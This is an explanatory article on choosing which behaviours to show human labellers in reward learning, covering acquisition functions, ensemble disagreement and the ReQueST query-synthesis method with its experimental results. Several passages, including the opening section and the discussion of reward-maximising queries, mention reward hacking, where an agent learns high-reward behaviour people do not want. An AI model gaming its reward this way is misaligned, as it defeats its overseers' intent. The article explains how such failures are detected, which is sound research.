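# Choosing which behaviours to show a person by reward-model uncertainty

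## How a system chooses what to ask a person about its objective

Reward learning is a way to give an AI system an objective that nobody has managed to write as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An engineer has to write the rule that produces the reward, which is easy for a board game but hard for driving a car or summarising an article. A slightly wrong rule can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent learns behaviour that earns a high reward but that the person would not want. Reward learning replaces the hand-written rule with a reward model, which uses past human judgements to predict how good a person would find a new behaviour. People can judge only a tiny part of what an agent might do, so the system also needs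 a way to choose which behaviours to show them. This is a problem in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner selects its own training examples.

### The loop

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the generic procedure:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the system stores what it did.
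2. The system selects queries. A query is one behaviour, or a pair of behaviours, that a labeller judges.
3. The system adds the new answers to the old ones and fits the reward model to all of them.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the rewards that the model predicts. The agent now behaves differently, which supplies new candidates, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The acquisition function is the formula that scores the candidates in step 2, and the system asks about whichever candidate scores highest. In pool-based selection, the candidates are existing behaviours, such as clips from the agent's training. In query synthesis, the system constructs a new behaviour to ask about. This lets it ask about situations the agent would seldom reach, but it requires some model of realistic behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that either way, the problem differs from textbook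 active learning because the agent's training keeps changing which behaviours are available to ask about.

Researchers commonly evaluate these algorithms with synthetic answers, and in nearly all experiments that compare acquisition functions, the labeller is a simulated person or another model. This makes the experiments cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out the fatigue, framing effects and order effects that psychologists find when real people state preferences.

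### From comparisons to rewards

A labeller can give an absolute verdict on a behaviour ("good", "unsafe") or compare two behaviours. Work on language models relies mostly on comparisons, because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe. The usual bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(1) and R(2) are the rewards of two behaviours, the probability that the labeller prefers the first is

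P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(2) − R(1)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training then searches for the rewards that make the collected answers most probable. Under this formula, the answer is nearly random when two behaviours have similar rewards, even if the labeller's preferences never change.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding ten to every reward changes no predicted answer, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. Two reward models can therefore assign very different numbers to the same behaviour and still predict the same answer to every comparison. With pairwise labels, the disagreement worth measuring between models is in the predicted preference, or in the difference in reward within a pair.

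Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each response relative to the original model.

### Why answers are the scarce resource

A simulated agent can produce millions of behaviours, and a language model can write as many responses as the budget allows, but people judge them more slowly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons, about the number used in one successful text-summarisation project, would take more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each. Kaufmann and colleagues found studies that used anywhere from tens of labels to millions.

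Rushing labellers can also make their answers less reliable. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers attributed this to time pressure, which had led labellers to treat copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A method that needed fewer answers would let people take more care over each. The argument has limits, since the later summarisation project found that discarding low-confidence labels generally did not improve its reward model, so more labels still help, even if they are mediocre.

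### Value of information, the ideal score

What one would like to know about a query is how much better the final agent would be if somebody answered it. This is the value of information. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, define it for reward learning as the gain in performance, in the environment where the agent will work, of an agent that optimises the updated reward model. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the calculation averages over the possible answers:

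value of a query = (expected performance of the best choice after the answer) − (expected performance of the best choice now)

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the same definition for recommender systems, with the best recommendation in place of the best choice.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. One is worth 0.6 for certain. The other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so it is worth 0.5 on average, and without more information the agent should take the certain 0.6. If a labeller first reveals the value of the uncertain option, the agent switches and gets 1 half the time and keeps the 0.6 the other half. Its average rises to 0.8, so the question is worth 0.2. If the uncertain option were instead worth either 0.5 or 0.1, the agent would still have something to learn, but it would take the 0.6 whatever the answer, so the question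 would be worth nothing.

This calculation is infeasible for realistic agents. For each possible answer to each candidate query, the system would have to refit the reward model and train a new agent on it. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, choosing one question would require fitting 20,000 reward models and training 20,000 agents. Reddy and colleagues add that the sum runs over every trajectory the new agent might follow, and that the designer may not know the environment in which the agent will work. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that optimising the value of information is intractable even when the world is simplified to a polytree, a network of variables that contains no loops. The problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which complexity theorists believe to be much harder than NP.

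The best question to ask now also depends on which questions will follow. Planning the whole sequence is a hard decision problem, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes optimal querying as NP-hard. So in practice, systems choose one query at a time, as if it were the last. Some do this with a simplified value of information. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separately estimates the value of learning each unknown reward, by comparing an agent that knows it with one that does not. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) computes an expected value for questions about which of two actions a robot should take, using two approximations. It assumes that no more questions will come, which makes the estimate too low. It also averages the value of future behaviour over the candidate tasks, which makes the estimate too high when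 those tasks will later call for different actions.

### Cheaper scores

Most systems replace the ideal with a score that they can compute from the current reward model. These scores fall into three families.

Uncertainty-seeking queries are those whose answers are most uncertain given the current data. The reasoning is that the agent can improve only if the predicted rewards change, and an answer is most likely to change them where they are uncertain. Systems usually find such queries by training an ensemble of reward models and looking for behaviour on which their predictions differ most. The models learn from the same set of answers, but start from different random settings or train on different samples of them.

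Reward-maximising queries show the labeller the behaviours that the reward model rates highest. They are useful even though the model already predicts the answer, because training will push the agent towards these behaviours, and some may be reward hacking. If the labeller rates one poorly, the system has found a mistake that would otherwise have reached the finished agent.

A system that seeks novelty chooses queries that are far from anything a labeller has judged, or that otherwise widen the coverage of the data, regardless of what the reward model predicts for them. Reddy and colleagues call novelty a naïve proxy for the value of information, but they use it because a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate, especially early in training.

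Thompson sampling, which does not fit neatly into any of the families, draws one plausible reward model at random, in practice one member of the ensemble, and chooses the option that this model rates highest. It behaves like a reward-maximising rule when the members agree about the best option, and its choices vary more when they disagree. Later work on chatbots compared a version that draws twice, to obtain a pair of responses, with Infomax, which chooses the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain.

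Random selection is the baseline for all of these. It takes almost no computation, and it samples behaviours in proportion to how often they occur, so it does not favour unusual ones. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based scores often beat random selection, but that random selection has done surprisingly well in some experiments, and that it is still an open question which score suits which situation.

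### Uncertainty sampling and query by committee

Researchers were comparing these strategies before reward learning existed. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced uncertainty sampling, which needs only one model. The system fits a classifier to the labels collected so far, computes the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to the class, and asks about the items whose probability is nearest to 0.5.

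Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten rare categories. Keywords that the Associated Press had already attached to its stories provided the answers. Each run started with three headlines that belonged to the category and added four at a time until it had 999. They compared uncertainty sampling with random selection and with relevance sampling, which asks about the headlines most likely to belong to the category and closely resembles the reward-maximising query. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of the category's headlines it found with the share of its finds that were correct. On stories about Burma, uncertainty sampling scored 0.653 and relevance sampling 0.201; on stories about bonds, they scored 0.636 and 0.541. Random selection usually needed 100,000 headlines or more to match what uncertainty sampling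 achieved with fewer than 1,000.

That last figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. No category covered more than one headline in 200, so a random sample contained hardly any positive examples. Random selection is a much stronger baseline where good and bad behaviours are both common. Also, in six of the ten categories, training on the 999 selected headlines gave better results than training on the entire set, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their classifier made poor use of large samples.

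Two years earlier, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the use of disagreement between several models to choose questions. Its algorithm trains a committee of an even number of models on the same answers, drawing each model at random from the version space, the set of all models that fit those answers perfectly. It then looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative. Either answer rules out a large share of the remaining models. As the committee grows, each question comes closer to cutting the version space exactly in half, which would yield one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry.

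Seung and colleagues demonstrate choosing queries by committee with the high-low game, in which the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 and hears only whether each guess is too high or too low. Random guesses increasingly land outside the interval where the number can still be and give the learner no new information, so the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. When a committee chooses the guesses, the error falls exponentially. They found the same contrast for a perceptron, a very simple neural network, learning to imitate another perceptron.

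These results assume a labeller who never errs and a committee whose candidates include the exact truth. Lewis and Gale already thought both conditions problematic for real tasks. The method was also slow in practice, because it searched through random inputs until it found one the committee disagreed on, and this took longer as the models improved. Seung and colleagues remarked that building the query directly might be better in this respect.

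### Two kinds of uncertainty

The assumption that a labeller never errs does not hold for people. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the researchers in one summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that the labellers in a later project on following instructions agreed at about the same rate, even after a screening test. A reward model's score for an answer can therefore be uncertain for two reasons. One is a lack of data, called epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce. The other is noise in the judgements themselves, called aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many labels the system collects.

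Uncertainty sampling runs the two together. A predicted probability of 0.5 may mean that nobody has asked about anything similar, or it may mean that people have answered many similar questions and split evenly. Only in the former case is another answer worth much. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that separates them. It starts from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, which is zero for a certain answer and highest for an even split. The score is

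(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions)

where the individual predictions come from the various models that remain plausible given the data. The left-hand term is total uncertainty. The right-hand term is the part that would remain even if one knew which model was correct, in other words the noise. What is left is the mutual information between the answer and the model, the amount that the answer is expected to reveal about which model is right. It is large when each plausible model makes a confident prediction and the predictions conflict.

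Houlsby and colleagues tested the score on existing data sets with known labels, including three pairwise-preference tasks that they derived from tables of numbers, so no person answered any queries. On an artificial data set with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes, selection by total entropy did badly, and so did a committee method that counted votes. On many of the real data sets, total entropy did just as well as mutual information, presumably because those data contained little noise. Over all the classification tasks, the next best method was a decision-theoretic one, which is more similar to the value of information. It needed a median of 1.4 more labels to reach the same accuracy, even though it took far more computing time and had access to the test inputs in advance. This is decent evidence that an information score can replace a method that needs much more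 computation when the goal is accurate classification, but the experiments did not test whether it can when the goal is a good agent.

### Four ways to measure disagreement

Take an ensemble of m reward models, in which model i gives probability pᵢ that the labeller will answer "good", or will prefer the first behaviour of a pair. Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities. Four measures are in common use:

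- **Average KL divergence from the mean:** (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄). The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far a prediction p departs from a prediction q. For two possible answers it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
- **Variance of the predicted preference:** (1/m) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)².
- **Vote entropy:** each model casts one vote for the answer that it rates more probable, and the score is the entropy of the vote shares.
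- **Mutual information:** H(p̄) − (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy. This is the score of Houlsby and colleagues with the ensemble as the set of plausible models, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) computes it in this way for pairs of trajectories, with Bradley-Terry supplying the probabilities.

Writing out the logarithms shows that the average KL divergence from the mean equals the ensemble's mutual information, so only three of the four measures are distinct. Variance usually ranks behaviours similarly but treats predictions near 0 or 1 differently. Predictions of 0.01 and 0.11 have the same variance as predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, but their KL score is about five times as high. Vote entropy is the crudest measure because it ignores confidence. It counts predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 as a total split,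 just as it does 0.99 and 0.01.

### A worked example

Suppose four reward models each estimate, for each of four candidate behaviours, the probability that a labeller would call it good. The numbers are invented. Entropies and divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats).

| Behaviour | Predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Average KL | Variance | Distance from labelled data |
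|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.0006 | small |
| B | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 | small |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | small |
| D | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | large |

A has the highest mean, so it is the reward-maximising query. B is the uncertainty-seeking query by any measure of disagreement. For each model, B's divergence from the mean is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, while C's is zero. Uncertainty sampling scores B and C equally, since both have a mean of 0.5 and therefore the same entropy. The average entropy of the members, which some reward-learning systems have used as their score, is worse because it ranks C above B. Kaufmann and colleagues object to that score because it measures aleatoric uncertainty. It steers the system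 towards the questions whose answers are closest to random, which are also the hardest for a person to answer.

High disagreement about B is not enough to make it worth asking about. If the agent had to perform only one of the four behaviours, it would perform A. If the labeller calls B good, the two models that predicted this gain weight, and the estimate for B rises from 0.5 to 0.82, which is still below A's 0.925. The system now has much better evidence about which models to trust, but the agent still performs A. Asking about B is worthwhile only if the new weights help the system choose between other behaviours whose estimates are closer.

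D is the novelty-seeking query, and a disagreement score would never select it. The four models agree completely on D although they have hardly any relevant data, so their agreement doesn't show that the data have settled the answer. They may agree because they share an architecture, a training set and perhaps a starting point, and so extend the same guess to unfamiliar cases. Gleave and Irving suspected something similar in their own ensemble, whose members all began as copies of a single language model and differed at the start only in their final layer. C may have the same problem, since four models that have learned nothing about a behaviour may well all predict 0.5. The formulas count such shared ignorance as noise in the labeller, and the mistake can't be detected from the four predictions alone.

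## ReQueST: synthesising behaviours to show a person

Most reward-learning systems have a person label behaviour that the agent has already produced. This is a problem when some behaviour is dangerous, since a robot would have to drive into a ditch before anyone could label that as bad. Reddy and colleagues avoid this with ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which learns to simulate the environment, constructs hypothetical behaviours in the simulation and asks a person to label them. The agent enters the real environment only when that person is satisfied with the reward model. ReQueST also makes it easy to compare ways of choosing queries, because the same loop produces uncertainty-seeking, novelty-seeking, reward-maximising and reward-minimising queries. In the original experiments, a simulated user with access to the true reward provided all the labels.

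The method assumes that the training and test environments have the same dynamics, meaning that actions have the same effects in both, though the agent may start from different places. The dynamics and the reward are both unknown at first, and the aim is for the agent to perform well in the test environment.

### Step 1: a simulator learned from recordings

The system first collects trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Reddy and colleagues let random policies act in the training environment, because these reach a wide variety of states. Such data are "off-policy": they do not come from the agent that will eventually do the task. The system then fits a generative model that gives each trajectory τ a likelihood:

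p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(s_T | s_(T−1), a_(T−1))

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each of the others is the probability that a state follows from the previous state and action. No factor covers the choice of action, so a foolish action does not lower the product if its consequences are plausible. This lets the system depict behaviour that no sensible agent would show. When the states are images, an encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such lists back into images.

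Random exploration can reach unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues answer that one simulator can serve any number of later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace the random data. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the second approach in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a 3D arena with apples to collect, and were told not to fall off its edge. They sometimes fell anyway, but when the researchers discarded those recordings and repeated the whole procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before. This works because a person can recognise that an agent is getting close to an edge, but there is no such warning when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is about to drop it.

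Reddy and colleagues considered the need for a simulator the main practical limitation of their method, because simulators of complex visual environments were hard to learn. Learned simulators are now much better. *Dreamer 4*, the system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), improves its policy entirely inside one. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that errors compound along an imagined trajectory and that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that the policy reaches only after it has changed. ReQueST is particularly exposed to these errors because it deliberately searches for unfamiliar behaviour.

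### Step 2: three labels and an ensemble

The labeller marks every transition in a query (a state, an action and the state that follows) as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward, with R(unsafe) ≤ R(neutral) ≤ R(good). The reward model is an ensemble of m neural networks, each of which gives a probability for each class. If p̄ is the average of their predictions, the predicted reward of a transition is

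R̂ = p̄(good) R(good) + p̄(neutral) R(neutral) + p̄(unsafe) R(unsafe)

Suppose the rewards for good, neutral and unsafe transitions are 1, 0 and −1. If the networks' average probabilities for these classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted reward is 0.6. If half the networks assign a probability of 1 to good and the other half assign a probability of 1 to unsafe, the predicted reward is 0, the same as if they had all assigned a probability of 1 to neutral. An agent that plans with R̂ would treat these two cases alike, and distinguishing them requires a measure of disagreement between the networks.

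All the networks train on all the labels, and only the random seed differs. They still disagree because a neural network has so many adjustable weights that many settings fit the same labels. The seed fixes the initial weights, and training from different initial weights usually ends at different settings. The networks make similar predictions close to the labelled transitions, but further away the labels don't constrain them, so each network's predictions still depend on its initial weights. Reddy and colleagues found that varying only the seed worked well in practice, without the common alternative of giving each network a different random sample of the data.

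The ensemble is a rough substitute for the committee of Seung and colleagues, because networks trained from different seeds may cover only a small part of the range of models that fit the answers.

### The four acquisition functions

The first score is the ensemble's disagreement, averaged over the transitions in the trajectory:

J_u(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where |τ| is the number of transitions and the KL divergence now runs over three classes. Reddy and colleagues chose it to find the labels most likely to change the reward model. They call it a form of uncertainty sampling, but it is closer to query by committee.

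The reward-maximising score is the total predicted reward:

J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(s, a, s′)

Its purpose is to expose reward hacking before the agent is deployed.

The reward-minimising score is J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ). It produces the behaviour the reward model rates worst, so the labeller can confirm that it is unsafe. Reddy and colleagues included this score because it helped in practice, not as a proxy for the value of information. Ordinary data may contain few seriously unsafe states, so a classifier trained on it would have few examples of that class to learn from.

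The novelty score compares the states in a new trajectory with those in the set D of trajectories that already have labels:

J_n(τ) = (1/|D|) Σ d(τ, τ′), summed over the trajectories τ′ in D

d(τ, τ′) = the average of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖) over all pairs of a state s from τ and a state s′ from τ′

Here f is the encoder from step 1, and ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ is the straight-line distance between two encoded states. The minus sign in front of the exponential makes d rise with distance, so identical states score −1, states at distance 1 score −0.37 and states at distance 3 score −0.05. Without the sign, the expression would measure similarity, and maximising it would reproduce old queries. Since d is never positive, it is not a distance in the usual sense, but maximising it still favours states that are further apart. Moving from distance 0 to 1 gains 0.63, while moving from 3 to 4 gains only 0.03,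 so the score mainly penalises near-copies of labelled states and adds little for moving further away. Reddy and colleagues expected it to help most in the early rounds.

ReQueST synthesises a separate trajectory for each score. Maximising a sum such as J₊ + J_n could produce behaviour that is both promising and new, but Reddy and colleagues kept the scores separate for simplicity.

### Lambda: informative against realistic

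To construct a query, the system searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four scores, p is the likelihood from step 1 and λ is a constant, zero or greater, that the designer sets. The search uses gradients: it calculates how a small change to each state and action would alter the total, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats. For image-based tasks it adjusts the short encoded lists, which takes less computation than adjusting pixels and keeps the images more realistic.

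The search changes the states as well as the actions. J does not require each state to follow from the last, so a car could be on the road one moment and on the far side of the map the next. The likelihood term discourages such jumps. When λ is zero, the queries can be incomprehensible to a person and unlike anything the agent will encounter. If λ is very high, the search stays so close to ordinary trajectories that it misses the interesting ones.

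Suppose a violent swerve has a disagreement score of 0.3 and a log-likelihood of −20, while a gentle drift towards the verge has 0.1 and −5. The swerve has the higher total at λ = 0.001 (0.28 against 0.095), but the drift has the higher total at λ = 0.1 (−0.4 against −1.7). The order switches at about λ = 0.013. The right λ also depends on which score is used, because J_u is an average over transitions and J₊ is a sum, so the same λ can constrain one query type much more than another.

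Realism matters because an answer to an unreadable question is of almost no use. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a failed 1992 attempt to train a network on handwritten digits by synthesising queries. The algorithm typically produced something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent.

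The likelihood term does not fully solve this, because a realistic behaviour can still be hard to judge. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, include the difficulty of answering in the score. They represent a person's ideal as a point in a space of items and assume that answers become unreliable when two items are nearly identical or too different to compare. The best pair is then centred on the current estimate of the ideal, lies along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and has a moderate gap between its items.

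Gradient search can stop at a local maximum, a trajectory that no small change improves even though a very different one would score higher. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *CRED* that this often happens when a system directly optimises the information gained from a pair of robot trajectories. Their system instead samples several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, plans the best trajectory for each, and asks about the most informative pair. Every candidate is therefore the best behaviour under some plausible reward, so the questions are closer to what the agent might actually do. The system also varies the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel. However, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a much simpler model than ReQueST's neural networks.

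### One round on the navigation task

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a simple task in which an agent moves around a square, trying to reach a goal region and avoid a trap region. In training, it starts at the lower left corner, (0, 0), from which it quickly finds the goal. In testing, it starts at the upper right corner, (1, 1), near the trap. An agent that learned only from its own training runs would probably never come across the trap, so nobody could label it.

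Consider a round early in training, when the ensemble has some labels but only a rough idea of the two regions.

1. The system synthesises the trajectory with the highest J_u + λ log p. Its points gather where some networks predict "good" or "unsafe" and others predict "neutral". The labeller marks each transition, and the system adds the answers to D.
2. It does the same with J₊. The trajectory heads for the goal but overshoots it, because the predicted good region is still too large. The labeller marks the points beyond the goal as neutral.
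3. With J₋, the trajectory heads for the area with the lowest predicted reward. If this is inside the trap, the labels confirm it. If it is harmless ground, they correct the model.
4. With J_n, the trajectory goes to a part of the square that has few labels. This query comes last, so it also keeps away from the three trajectories just labelled.
5. All m networks train again on the whole of D, and the next round begins.

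The networks do not change until step 5, so the answer to one query cannot improve the reward model used to synthesise the next query in the same round.

Over many rounds, the reward-maximising queries stop overshooting as the predicted goal shrinks to its proper size, and the uncertainty-seeking queries settle on the boundaries of the goal and the trap. The novelty-seeking queries end up in the corners of the square. They are still useful there because they show that the goal and trap are fairly small circles that do not extend into the corners.

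The second task was *Car Racing*, a video game in which the agent sees images and must cover as much road as possible without driving onto the grass. On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show queries from a fully trained reward model. When they tuned the system for realism, the reward-maximising query showed a car following the road around a bend, and the reward-minimising query showed a car leaving the road as fast as possible. The uncertainty-seeking car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. It may have slowed because J_u is an average over time, so a trajectory scores higher if it stays where the networks disagree. The novelty-seeking car stood still, which was unusual because most of the training data showed moving cars. When they tuned the system for information instead, the novelty-seeking car headed for the white void at the boundary of the map, while the other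 three queries showed more extreme versions of their earlier behaviour.

### When to stop asking

ReQueST has no fixed number of rounds. The labeller sees what the reward model currently rates as best and worst, and can stop when both ratings look right. The uncertainty-seeking queries also help the labeller decide when to stop. At first, the model is uncertain about them but a person can answer them easily. Once they are ambiguous to the person too, for instance because they show a car exactly on the edge of the road, the remaining uncertainty is mostly aleatoric and more queries would help little.

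Angluin and colleagues argue that such cases need not cause worry, because if a person could not say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter which label the finished classifier gives it. This argument is weaker at the edge of a cliff, where it is safer to count doubtful states as unsafe. The signal also depends on the search having found the important disagreements between the networks, and it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. The original experiments could not test the signal, because the simulated user followed an exact rule that left no question ambiguous.

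Rahtz and colleagues also left a person to decide when to stop, and they found it hard to tell how good a reward model was. A model's error on held-out labels poorly predicted how well the agent performed. They learned more by driving around the simulator by hand while watching the predicted rewards, but this was too slow for comparing many models. They chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the target environment, which they acknowledged would not be possible in a real application.

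### Step 3: a planning agent

In principle, any reinforcement-learning method could train the final agent on R̂. Reddy and colleagues use model-predictive control because step 1 has already produced the dynamics model it needs. At each step, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward over the next H steps, performs the first action, and plans again from the new state. It can therefore predict an unsafe state and avoid it, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error would have to visit the state first. The plan is only as good as the simulator and the reward model, so the agent will head for any state within reach whose predicted reward is wrongly high. The reward-maximising queries are meant to expose such errors beforehand.

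### Real people as labellers

For their apple-collecting task, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the three labels with "reward sketches", in which a contractor watched each clip and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and only about ten showed the agent eating an apple. This illustrates why synthesis can help, since random behaviour seldom includes the events that matter most. A second round added 100 reward-maximising and 100 reward-minimising clips. They left out the uncertainty-seeking and novelty-seeking queries, so their experiment is evidence that people can label synthetic behaviour, but not that disagreement is a good way to choose it.

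The people struggled with the picture quality. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. People were instructed to draw a zero whenever a clip was too blurred to follow, so an unreadable query added a false "neutral" to the data.

Synthesis can also be slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST on *Car Racing* with labels from a real user. A 50-step query took over three minutes to compute. The best ReQueST model needed 75 queries, which took about 242 minutes to compute and 102 minutes to label. The user therefore spent most of the session waiting, although ReQueST is designed to save the user's time.

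Their alternative was to let the user drive in the learned simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, deliberately including some unsafe driving, and then to label random segments of those drives. The segments were more varied than ReQueST's (25.6 against 14.4 on a measure of diversity). With the same three kinds of label, the resulting agent also earned a higher average reward, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06, from ten trials of each agent). When a person can perform the task by hand, five minutes of demonstration may be a competitive alternative to all four acquisition functions.

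## ReQueST's results: which kind of query helped where

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. They removed each of the four query types in turn and measured how much worse the results became. Simulated labellers following fixed rules answered all the queries. Each reward model was an ensemble of four networks, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

### Three tasks with a simulated labeller

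The simplest task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The system synthesises an image and the labeller identifies the digit, with no sequence of actions involved. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST could still generate queries about the test digits because its image generator had learned from all ten. The labeller was a nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that labels an image by finding the most similar images in a labelled collection.

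In the navigation task, the agent starts near the trap only in testing. The labeller marked each position as in the goal, in the trap or in neither. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner that could land anywhere on the map, so the labeller was in effect judging one point at a time.

*Car Racing* used clips of 50 steps. Its labeller called a step good if the car reached a new patch of road and unsafe if the car left the road. Reddy and colleagues used the same environment for training and testing because they considered the task hard enough without a shift between the two.

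The experiments compared ReQueST with two baselines in which the same labeller evaluated real behaviour from the training environment. The behaviour came from an agent that optimised the current reward model in one baseline and from an agent that acted at random in the other.

### What synthesis gained

In navigation, ReQueST's reward model learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe without the agent ever visiting one, and the finished agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's agent still did not always reach the goal. A chart published by Leike and Reddy shows its success rate fluctuating between about 0.6 and 0.8, while the baselines stayed at zero. In *Car Racing*, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, and both baselines remained below 1,000.

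The navigation task was bound to favour ReQueST, since the baselines' agents rarely came near the trap in training. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the same methods in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on MNIST and navigation, and sometimes did worse. Real behaviour is better training data if the agent will face the same situations again. In *Car Racing*, however, ReQueST beat the baselines even when the training and test environments were the same. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the baselines' queries, which had little variety and seldom showed the car off the road.

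These comparisons change both where the behaviour comes from and how the system chooses it. Another experiment isolates the effect of the choice by giving the baseline the same generative model and having it sample at random. ReQueST still needed fewer labels, learning faster on MNIST and navigation and doing significantly better in *Car Racing*. In navigation, random sampling meant picking points uniformly across the square, which eventually finds the trap. Synthesis was therefore enough to discover the trap in this small world, and the acquisition functions mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

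### Removing one query type at a time

| Task | Measure of performance | Without uncertainty-seeking | Without novelty-seeking | Without reward-maximising | Without reward-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Probability given to the correct digits | Worse | Worse early, better later | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Navigation | Accuracy on points from the whole map | Worse | No harm | No harm | No harm |
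| *Car Racing* | Reward earned by the agent | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Largest loss |

On MNIST, the uncertainty-seeking queries were ambiguous but coherent digits. The novelty-seeking queries looked grainy and repeated the same few digits, even though they were far from the labelled images by the encoder's measure of distance. This explains why they helped when the system had few labels but wasted labels later.

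The MNIST experiments used only uncertainty-seeking and novelty-seeking queries, since reward-maximising and reward-minimising queries make little sense for a task with a single step. Removing one type therefore tested the other alone. Late in training, uncertainty-seeking queries alone did better than a mixture of the two. In the other two tasks, removing one type left three, so the experiments never tested any type alone.

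In *Car Racing*, the reward-minimising queries supplied examples of unsafe driving, which are rare in ordinary data, as Reddy and colleagues had intended. Kazantzidis and colleagues also found information about danger valuable in this game, this time with real users. They asked each user which of two clips was better and whether safety was the reason. A preference based on safety counted for more in training. For example, the reward model might learn to predict it with a probability of 1 instead of 0.75. These justifications could make the agent significantly safer, though it sometimes performed worse.

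Reddy and colleagues suggest that uncertainty-seeking queries are useful where uncertainty can be estimated accurately, as on MNIST and in navigation. This is plausible, since a network that takes two coordinates as input is easier to get right than one that takes compressed video frames. But they did not report how well the ensemble's disagreement tracked its errors in any task, and the tasks differed in other ways that could explain the pattern. For instance, unsafe examples were especially scarce in *Car Racing*.

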